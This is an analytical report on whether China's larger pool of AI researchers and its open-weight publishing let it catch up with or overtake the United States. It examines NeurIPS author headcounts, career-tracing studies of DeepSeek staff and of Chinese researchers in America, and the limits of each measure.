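# China's AI research talent and open research: their effect on the pace of progress relative to the United States

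## The argument that talent and openness speed up Chinese AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American ones have led for most of the time since OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have far more of the specialised chips that AI needs. Chinese laboratories have stayed in contention anyway. Many observers put this down to people and working habits, and some of them expect China to take the lead. Their argument has four steps:

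1. China has more trained researchers, so its laboratories try more ideas.
2. The laboratories publish the methods that work, so one laboratory's success soon reaches the others.
3. Many domestic rivals build those successes into new models quickly.
4. China's pace of progress therefore rises relative to that of the United States.

Few people make the whole argument at once. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, came close in his letter *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (30 July 2025), though he did not mention the number of researchers. He argued that shared knowledge and fierce competition give China "a path" to surpass the United States. In his account, Chinese companies release their models, undercut each other's prices and poach each other's employees. American companies keep their methods secret, so knowledge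 moves between them mainly when one hires another's staff, which is slow and expensive.

At a Washington conference in October 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, repeatedly said that half of the world's AI researchers come from China, and gave this as the reason the United States could fall behind (Chon, *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*, 2025). Huang had a commercial reason to stress people over hardware, because Nvidia stood to gain from looser limits on chip sales to China. Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who had no such interest, published a study in April 2025 of the staff of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. More than half of them had never left China to study or work, and Zegart called the company's success with them an "early-warning indicator" for America (The Washington Times, 2025).

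Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, adds the role of users to the argument. Cheap open models attract adopters, and adoption leads to further versions, which attract more adopters. Luong concluded that China can "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints". "Compute" means computing power. Here and below, "the frontier" means the most capable models publicly available at a given date.

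### How laboratories train a model, and what they release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. The model goes through trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next one. After each batch, the training program calculates how much every weight contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. By the end, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

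A later stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, usually many times each, and a checker scores each attempt by whether the answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Laboratories use this stage heavily for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Between the two stages, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers, which can come from a rival's model, a practice called distillation.

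The "ideas" in the argument are mostly changes to this procedure, such as a way for the model to look back over a long text with less computation, or a better mix of training data. A researcher can think of such a change without any chips, but needs them to train a model and find out whether the change works.

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, test it, train it further and build products on it. They can also see its architecture (how its parts fit together), but usually not the training data, full training code, failed experiments or total cost. Chinese announcements tend to call such models "open source", but as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains, the phrase mostly means open weights.

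A rival who downloads a model's weights gets the model but not the methods used to build it. Those methods spread through the technical reports that Chinese laboratories tend to publish alongside the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four prominent Chinese model families and found a public report for each. DeepSeek's report came out two days after its model, and the slowest took two and a half weeks.

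### The laboratories

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funds it. The cloud-computing arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes the Qwen models, which come in many sizes. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama, from the American company Meta, as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup backed by Alibaba and its rival Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its backers include state entities and big technology companies. MiniMax, also a startup, makes language and video models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes the Doubao language models and the Seedance video models.

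Tsinghua and Peking universities, both in Beijing, are China's two most prestigious and train many of the researchers these companies hire. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models, so the field extends well beyond the famous ones.

The leading American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

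### A short timeline

- 2017: China's government publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which champions "open source" as a way of pooling the country's strengths.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. ChatGPT appears the next month.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Nvidia soon suffers the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history.
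- April 2026: DeepSeek brings out V4. At the end of July it opens a finished version of the smaller V4-Flash to developers, with the final V4-Pro still to come, as Liu reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026).
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Eleven days later it releases the weights, a technical report and key parts of the software that powered the training. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
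- September 2026: Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, takes the top open-weight place on the Artificial Analysis index with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as Franzen reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026).
- November 2026: Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max and says that it outperforms Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Moonshot has released K3.1 Pro's weights. Alibaba keeps those of Qwen4-Max private and promises only smaller open versions, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

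### Where the chain could break

China now employs a larger share of top AI researchers than the United States does, according to a Carnegie China study covered in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. People mostly agree about the supply of researchers but disagree about whether researchers are what Chinese laboratories lack.

Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, argued in the spring of 2025 that Chinese laboratories lack chips. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that same year, but did not think this would settle much. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a competitive one. But the shortage means China can try fewer approaches, support fewer companies at the frontier and serve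 fewer users. If Heim is right, another thousand researchers without more chips would add many proposals but few tested ideas. One way to check is to see whether laboratories with more researchers per chip find more methods that work, or just have longer queues for the machines.

Chinese laboratories adopt each other's methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had devised a form of attention that needs less computation, and that Z.ai had adopted it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others. Chan (2026) also said that distillation from American models is serious but does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese papers and reports contain real innovations that American researchers recognise.

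But American researchers can read those papers too, so openness narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese laboratories more than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), probably the most careful sceptical treatment of the subject, makes this its central test. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has in effect confirmed that foreign researchers and developers benefit too. In People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), Yang said with some pride that Chinese open models were becoming a benchmark for developers worldwide and important specimens for research institutions overseas.

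Open publication may help Chinese laboratories more than American ones, even though the Americans can read Chinese research and keep their own methods to themselves. Without publication, a dozen Chinese laboratories with few chips each would have to run the same expensive experiments separately. An American company with ten times the compute saves less by reading the results, since it could have run the experiments anyway. This argument is plausible but still has to be shown, and it depends on the Chinese laboratories staying open, which Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max suggests they may not.

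Chinese laboratories overtake one another quickly. Z.ai was the favourite in June 2026 after releasing GLM-5.2, and its share price had risen more than elevenfold by mid-July. Then Kimi K3 came out and Z.ai's shares lost 40% in two days, Fortune (2026) reported. This rivalry gives every laboratory a reason to release models quickly, but it also spreads scarce chips over many companies, each paying for its own large training runs. A long list of new models is therefore weak evidence of faster national progress, since ten laboratories that reach the same level in the same quarter advance the country's best model only once.

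The last step of the argument compares China with the United States, so American talent has to be counted too. The United States has many talented researchers, a good number of them Chinese. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (12 November 2026), attributes this partly to salaries and partly to chips. He says researchers from China come because they get much more compute. If so, the hardware gap also draws some talent from China to the United States.

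### Three different claims

People who accept the argument draw at least three conclusions from it: that China is catching up faster, that it is staying close behind, and that it will overtake the United States. Writers easily switch from one to another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 came out, opens by describing a model that had caught up with the American frontier of a few weeks earlier, so a small American lead remained despite the headline. The same week, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" but put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks", as Shen noted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

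The claims can be distinguished by the capability lag, the number of months between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is eight months in one January and four months the next. At the start, the best Chinese model is where the American frontier stood eight months earlier, and a year later it is where the frontier stood eight months after the start. China has covered sixteen months of American progress in twelve months, so it has moved a third faster than the United States. Had the lag stayed at eight months, China would have covered twelve months of progress and only matched the American pace, however impressive its models were.

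Evidence that China is catching up faster would be a lag that shrinks over several generations of models on independent tests. A single release is not enough, because the gap narrows when a strong Chinese model comes out and widens again with the next American one. Even a shrinking lag would not show that talent or openness was the cause, since Chinese laboratories might have obtained more chips or distilled more from other models over the same period.

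China needs only a short, roughly constant lag to stay close behind the United States, and many sceptics accept that it has one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* praises China's "amazing AI talent", but its scenario still has China three to six months behind through 2028 because of compute. In November 2026, Wang put the lag at six to nine months. Talent is one possible explanation for how China keeps pace with a fraction of the chips. Another is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because knowing that something can be done saves many experiments. Epoch AI recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute, although OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked.

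To overtake the United States, a Chinese model would have to outperform every public American model across a broad range of tests, and Chinese models would have to keep that lead through the next few American releases. Kimi K3 does not meet this standard, because it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding but came third overall. Copying a rival's methods and training on its outputs help a laboratory catch up, but of the three routes that Epoch AI considers, only out-innovating the leaders gives it a chance of passing them. Another sign to look for is therefore important methods that appear first in Chinese laboratories and that American ones then adopt. Starrs and Slabaugh's *Will China win the AI race?* (2025) recounts that Huang told a London summit in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", then softened the remark. He had given research talent as one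 reason, but for that talent to put China ahead, it would have to produce methods of this kind.

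## Counting elite researchers at conferences

The argument starts from the claim that China has more trained researchers. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts count people who publish conference papers instead. Conferences are the main place to publish AI research, as journals are in most sciences. Reviewers score each submitted paper without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers accept the highest-rated ones. Most of the headcounts use the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which meets every December and accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In these studies, an "elite researcher" is anyone named on an accepted NeurIPS paper, from a famous professor to a doctoral student with a first publication.

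### The Carnegie China study

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the latest count in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* on 23 September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference. Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40% of these authors, or 10,280 people according to *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026). They took the career data from OpenReview, where authors submit NeurIPS papers and list their own degrees and jobs. *More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI coding tools processed the profiles and people checked the results.

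The study continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025. Ma and Yang kept MacroPolo's method but used a larger sample. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, whatever their nationality, and their workplace as the country where they currently work or study. An employee of the Chinese company Tencent who lives in the United States therefore counts as working in the United States. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

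The table compares the two most recent editions. The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), which used MacroPolo's data.

| | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 867 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 18% | 13% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
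| All researchers who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| All researchers who work in the United States | 46% | 34% |

For every 100 researchers in the United States, there were 58 in China in 2022 and 119 by 2025. Jensen Huang has said that half of the world's AI researchers come from China. This fits the row on first degrees if NeurIPS authors are representative of all researchers, but it does not mean that half of the world's AI researchers work in China.

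Ma and Yang also reported a net "brain gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net "brain drain" of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there (for China, roughly 4,170 minus 5,900). They therefore include moves made at any point in people's careers, not only in 2025, and cover only the 40% of authors in the sample. Scaled up to all 25,677 authors, the American gain would be about 5,400 and the Chinese loss about 4,300. More NeurIPS authors now work in China than in any other country, but China is still a large net exporter of them.

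### Why China's share rose

A country's share of researchers depends on how many it educates, how many of those it keeps and how many it attracts from elsewhere. For China the last group is tiny, so a simple multiplication gets close to the full answer:

share working in China ≈ share with a first degree from China × retention rate

For 2022 this gives 0.46 × 0.57, or 26%, and for 2025, 0.57 × 0.69, or 39%. The Information reported measured shares of 27.1% and 40.6%. The difference of about one point in each year comes from people who took their first degree abroad and then went to work in China. Attracting foreigners therefore explains almost none of China's rise.

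About half of the rise in China's share of the workforce between 2022 and 2025 came from producing a larger share of researchers, and about half from keeping more of them. If China had produced its 2025 share of researchers but kept only 57% of them, as in 2022, its share of the workforce would have risen about six points, to 32.5%. If it had kept 69% but produced only its 2022 share, its share of the workforce would have risen five and a half points, to just under 32%. The remaining point or so comes from the two changes together, because China kept a higher percentage of a larger group.

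That split is imprecise because the 2022 figures come from a random sample of only 186 papers. MacroPolo put the margin of error at 7% for all authors and higher for subgroups such as those with a Chinese degree. Retention explains only about a quarter of the rise if the true retention rate in 2022 was 64%, but about 60% of the rise if the rate was 50%. China's overall share rose by more than 13 points, which is too much to be due to sampling error, and both causes probably contributed.

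The trend is likely to last longer if its main cause is intake rather than retention. Intake follows from university places that China created years ago, so it changes slowly. Retention depends on jobs, pay and American visa rules, and could reverse within a few years.

One of the study's headline comparisons is unreliable because the 2022 sample is so small. Ma and Yang wrote that in 2022 there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, and that by 2025 the ratio had fallen to 30 to 1. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, an earlier edition found that 38% of top researchers at American organisations came from China, which is roughly 150 of the 867 authors in the 2022 sample. A ratio of 46 to 1 therefore implies only about three American-origin researchers in China. One or two more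 would have changed the ratio greatly, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence that Americans are moving to China.

### Did the United States lose researchers?

The American share fell by 12 points, but the conference roughly doubled in size over the same three years, so the American count could still have risen.

In 2025, 34.2% of the 25,677 authors were in the United States, or about 8,800 people, and 40.6% were in China, or about 10,400. The 2022 total is an estimate based on MacroPolo's sample, which had 867 authors on 186 papers. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers that year, so the same ratio gives about 12,450 authors, of whom about 5,800 worked in the United States and about 3,400 in China. The true total was probably somewhat lower, since scaling up counts some people with several papers more than once.

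The number of authors in the United States grew by about half, while the number in China tripled. The American increase is fairly certain, because even if the American share in 2022 was at the top of its margin of error, about 53%, the country had only about 6,650 authors that year, well below the later count of 8,800.

In the study, a larger share of Chinese-origin researchers now stay in China, but their share of the American workforce also rose, from 38% to 42%. Both shares could rise because the group itself has grown so much. By the same estimates, the number of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who work outside China went from about 2,500 to about 4,500. On the study's figures, Chinese-origin researchers in the United States now clearly outnumber those with an American first degree, who make up about a third.

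A shrinking American share does not slow American laboratories down, because they lose no researchers when more authors from China get papers accepted. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of researchers in China grew about four times as fast in percentage terms as the number in the United States. If people were the only input to research, that would raise China's pace relative to America's without any decline in the United States.

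### The earlier editions

MacroPolo's first look at the question used the 2018 conference. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite research and around a quarter of the wider upper tier. The first full tracker followed a year later, from 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019. In it, MacroPolo (2020) concluded that the United States had a "substantial lead" that rested on attracting foreigners. China was already the largest source of researchers, with 29%, but most of them left. (The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later went back to these 675 people to see where they had moved.)

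By the 2022 conference, China's share of first degrees had jumped to 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Ma and Yang's figures now imply 46% for that year, a negligible difference. Worldwide, the share of researchers working outside the country where they took their first degree fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022.

For the 2022 edition, besides its random sample, MacroPolo looked up all 955 researchers who wrote that year's 190 oral presentations, the papers that organisers selected for talks on stage. These were roughly the top 2% of submissions. The United States was "far and away" the leading place to work for this group, a finding that later headlines leave out. Three years later, China leads among all accepted authors, but that does not show which country leads among the best of them.

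### Why other counts give different totals

The Economist published its own analysis of NeurIPS 2025 in March 2026, six months before Carnegie China. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, the analysis found that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed, more than double the 2019 share, and about 37% of top researchers were based in China. Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for 1%, according to ifeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

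The gap between The Economist's 37% and Carnegie China's 41% comes from their estimates of how many authors took their first degrees in China. The Economist's more exact figure is 51%, while Carnegie China's is 57%. Both analyses put retention at about 69 or 70%, and multiplying 51% by 70% gives 36%, close to the published 37%. One possible cause of the difference is the OpenReview profiles. Senior researchers may be less likely to list where they studied as undergraduates, so a sample of people with complete profiles would lean towards younger researchers, among whom Chinese graduates are more common. Despite the gap, the two independent analyses agree on the trend.

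The retention figures also allow an estimate for 2019. If China produced 29% of all NeurIPS authors that year and kept less than 35% of its graduates, only about a tenth of NeurIPS authors worked in China. That share rose to 27% and then to about 40% over the next six years.

Digital Science, a research technology company, counted a much broader group. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, studied AI research from 2000 to 2024 using Dimensions, a database of publications, grants and patents. The company's release, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), put China's talent pool at 30,000 active AI researchers. By November 2026, ifeng was reporting Digital Science figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) covered a separate report that counted 52,000 researchers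 in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. Of the 52,000, 3,453 were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba.

These totals are three to five times the number of NeurIPS authors in China because they include people who publish AI papers anywhere, including in minor journals and applied fields. The jump from 30,000 to 51,000 in little over a year is too fast to come from hiring. It more likely reflects a change in who counts as "active", which Ellis's release does not define. The American figure also seems too low. If the country had only 14,000 active AI researchers, more than 60% of them would have had a paper at NeurIPS 2025, compared with about 20% of China's. More likely, the database count misses many people who do AI research in American companies, or uses criteria that exclude them.

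China's advantage over the United States shrinks as the standard for counting researchers rises. China has 3.6 researchers for every American researcher in the Dimensions data, but only 1.2 among NeurIPS authors, and the United States was far ahead among researchers with oral papers in 2022. MacroPolo had noticed the same tendency in citation-based studies, where China's share is larger when fewer citations are required. Using the 51,000 figure as evidence that China has nearly four times America's talent therefore relies on the loosest of these measures.

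### How good a measure is a NeurIPS paper?

Ma and Yang argued that using the same conference in every edition allows "apples-to-apples comparisons over time", and that the researchers who publish there, whom they called the "Navy Seals" of the field, are the people most likely to move the technology forward. MacroPolo had earlier said it preferred acceptances to citations because survey papers collect citations easily, groups of researchers can agree to cite one another, and work from some countries gets noticed less. Hiding authors' names from reviewers avoids some of these problems. Authors also do not have to attend the conference to have a paper accepted, so visa problems should not distort the count much.

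This series on elite AI researchers goes back further than any other, but both the conference and the way it was sampled changed between 2022 and 2025, so the figures for those two years are not fully comparable.

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes how hard it had become to find enough reviewers and keep decisions consistent. The acceptance rate barely changed. It was 25.7% in 2022 and 25.8% in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, and 24.5% in 2025. This steady rate doesn't prove that the conference is as selective as ever, because the organisers are accepting the same fraction of a much larger pool. When twice as many people submit papers, twice as many are counted as "elite", whether or not they are as good as before.

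Dilution may not affect both countries equally. By the estimates above, the conference gained about 13,200 authors between 2022 and 2025, of whom just over half work in China and less than a quarter in the United States. If these newcomers are weaker on average than the researchers who published there in 2022, China's total includes more of the weaker researchers. But the field has grown enormously since ChatGPT's release, and many of the newcomers may be excellent researchers who were still students in 2022.

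The obvious test is to repeat MacroPolo's count of the top 2%. In 2025 the main track had 77 oral papers and 683 "spotlights", the next rank down, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. Together they make up 3.5% of submissions. If China also leads among the researchers who wrote these 760 papers, dilution explains little. The best-paper awards are far too few to settle the question, but they show that researchers at Chinese companies can reach the very top. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) noted in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers.

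**Sampling.** For 2022, MacroPolo drew papers at random and looked up each author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. Ma and Yang used self-reported profiles and software. Chance alone would shift the results of their much larger sample by less than one percentage point, but a large sample does not remove bias if the people in it differ from those left out. When a profile is out of date, a researcher who has just moved is counted in the old country. Coverage also seems to have widened. MacroPolo's 2,671 papers were the main track. The 2025 main track had about 5,290 papers, so the other 500 or so in Carnegie China's total probably come from smaller tracks for datasets and position papers.

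Figures from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, suggest that these changes did not create China's lead. The site lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the United States in the main track, a ratio of 1.33 to 1, compared with 1.19 in Carnegie China's count. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because Paper Copilot's list includes 251 rejected papers and may count a prolific author several times. China also came first in a third count, which went viral there in July 2026 and assigned each paper to the country where its first author worked. The commentator Xi Chunying objected in Huxiu's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026) that this count showed strength in research, not in AI as a whole, but accepted the trend as real.

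Counting authors only at NeurIPS, which leans towards the theory of neural networks and deep learning, misses strong researchers who send their best work that year to another conference, such as ICML or ICLR. It also misses engineers who keep ten thousand chips running through a training run but never write papers, although frontier laboratories badly need them. Most NeurIPS papers do not obviously concern language models. Five variants of the term "large language model" are among the conference's most common keywords, but they appear 584 times across 5,526 papers, so at most about one in ten papers uses any of them. Other papers on language models will carry different keywords, but a good part of the 10,400 authors in China and the 8,800 in the United States work on problems with no direct bearing on the next frontier model.

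### The missing laboratories

The most serious gap in conference counts is researchers at the American companies that build the frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their core research, so most of the people who do it have no reason to appear among NeurIPS authors. In Paper Copilot's list for NeurIPS 2025, Google is the only company among the top eight institutions, with 550 entries to Tsinghua University's 859. Google ranked first in Carnegie China's ranking in 2022 but has since lost that place to Peking University. This could be because Google has fewer good researchers, but it could equally be because they publish less.

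Praas and colleagues observed that many leading authors now combine a university post with a job at a major AI laboratory. MacroPolo classified such authors by the institution in the email address on their paper, so a professor who spends most of the week at a company could count as an academic. This rarely changes the country an author is counted under, but it makes universities look more important to AI research than they are.

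China's lead is small enough that elite researchers who don't publish at NeurIPS could erase it. The gap is 6.4% of 25,677 authors, or about 1,600 people. The two countries would be level if the United States had 1,600 more of these uncounted researchers than China. China has some too, particularly company staff who write technical reports for their models and skip the conferences. But given how many researchers the American laboratories employ, a difference of that size is quite possible.

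Some direct evidence suggests that these hidden researchers differ from the ones in the count. The Economist looked at the people OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese university, as ifeng reported. Around 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a first degree from a Chinese university. The GPT-5 list probably includes many people who are not researchers, which would explain part of the difference. Laboratories also vary. According to a leaked list in the same report, half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that conference authors are representative of the workforce that builds frontier models. The headcounts are good evidence that China has overtaken the United States in the number of people who publish high-level AI research, but much weaker evidence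 about which country has more people working on the frontier.

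## Tracing careers: who stays, who leaves and who returns

A headcount records where people work on one date, so it can't show whether China's share rose because researchers came home from America or because they never went. Two American teams have traced individual careers, and their main results seem to conflict. Most of the DeepSeek authors who had studied or worked abroad ended up in China, but nearly nine in ten of the Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

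### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's technical reports name as many as 200 people each, from engineers to data labellers, so the author lists come close to covering the whole staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for the 223 names on the company's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institutions that authors give on their papers, which in date order form a rough career history. Zegart and Johnston's update, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

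| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Authors on every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | about 1,200 |

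Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with American ties had them for only one year. Johnston and Zegart found that a longer stay in the United States did not make an author more likely to remain there, but only thirteen authors had stayed long, so they could easily have missed a real connection.

The result on home-grown staff matters most for China's pace, because it shows that a Chinese company can build strong models without sending most of its people abroad first. But DeepSeek isn't becoming more home-grown. The share of its staff with all-China careers fell slightly, and the share with American ties rose from 24% to 30%. Foreign experience is also more common in the company's core group, the Key Team, where only ten of the 31 members have all-China careers.

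These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also have appeared on the first five, so the Key Team, which still numbers 31, should be the same 31 people. But in 2025 fourteen of them had all-China careers, and a year later only ten did. Some may have taken posts abroad, but it is more likely that OpenAlex revised how it identified them.

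OpenAlex uses software to match names to papers, and thousands of Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters. The 2025 study's list of American affiliations includes Boston Children's Hospital and the company FuelCell Energy. It also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. The software probably picked up the last two from a paper's small print. Zegart and Johnston even record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his businesses there.

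A wrong match usually makes someone who never left China appear to have been abroad, so the true all-China share is probably above 53.5%. Missing records push the share the other way, because OpenAlex doesn't show a master's degree abroad that led to no paper. Wrong matches also inflate citation counts, because a merged profile combines two people's papers. This may have raised the average of 4,108 citations for the 80 authors with American ties, whom Johnston and Zegart describe as the most accomplished group.

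Zegart and Johnston used the citation figures to challenge the popular view that DeepSeek's researchers were young and untested. In early 2025 the median Key Team member had 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 report. OpenAI's average was far higher, at 4,403 against 1,554, because a few of its authors were famous. The comparison gives fair support to the idea that DeepSeek's core team had a respectable research record before its breakthrough. The later jump in citations adds little, because each citation of the R1 paper counts for everyone listed on it, so by 2026 the figures partly measured the success they were supposed to explain.

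### Chinese researchers in America, six years on

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returned to MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at an American institution at the time. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

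Many of the 87 had moved from universities into industry. Forty-one worked for American companies, forty were professors, and the other six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who came to America for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87% is only slightly lower. They had many reasons to leave in the intervening years. Visa renewals took longer from 2018, prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, and the pandemic cut off travel. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

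A sample of 100 is small, but it puts the true share that stayed between 79% and 92%. Losing 13 people in six years is a little over 2% a year. At that rate, with no new arrivals, half the group would leave in about thirty years.

Sheehan and Zhuang sorted researchers by the country where their employer is headquartered. A researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed in the United States, and one who joined ByteDance's California office would count as having left. This probably affects only a few of the hundred.

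A more serious limit is that everyone in the sample had reached America by 2019, and the field has grown a lot since then. *China AI Atlas*, a website that follows researchers with Chinese affiliations through their OpenReview profiles, lists 164 people who finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025. Those figures exaggerate the growth somewhat, because older graduates who stopped publishing drop out of the website's sample. But the people who were in America in 2019 are a shrinking part of the field, and the fact that they stayed is little evidence of what the young researchers who now outnumber them will do.

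Sheehan and Zhuang suspected that fewer young Chinese researchers were coming to the United States. In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were at American institutions. Later headcounts imply that the share fell to about 38% in 2022 and 25% in 2025. Departures from the United States of 2% a year can't explain a fall that steep, so most of it must come from new researchers who stay in China from the start.

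Anecdotal evidence from the American side supports this. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that it had become "very hard for us to find any applicant" from Tsinghua or Peking University.

### Why both results can be true

Zegart and Johnston chose people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, while Sheehan and Zhuang chose people who were already in the United States. A hypothetical population shows how much this difference matters.

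Suppose 1,000 researchers take their first degrees in China. Six hundred never leave, and the other 400 go to the United States, where 350 stay and 50 later return to China. A Chinese laboratory publishes papers with 60 authors from this group. It values American experience, so it hires many of the returnees. A few of its authors are former interns or outside collaborators who now live in the United States.

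| | Whole population | Authors of the laboratory's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never left China | 600 | 32 |
| Went to the United States and returned | 50 | 20 |
| Went to the United States and stayed | 350 | 8 |

Of the 400 people who went to America, 350 (87.5%) are still there. The laboratory's papers have 28 authors with American experience, 20 of whom (71%) are in China. Both percentages are correct because they describe different groups.

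The gap arises because returnees are more likely than stayers to appear on the papers. 40% of returnees do (20 out of 50), compared with about 2% of stayers (8 out of 350), a 17.5-fold difference. The population has one returnee for every seven stayers, so this difference produces 2.5 returnees for every stayer among the authors, which gives the 71%. If the laboratory hired ten more of the returnees already in China, the figure would rise to 79% without anyone else leaving America.

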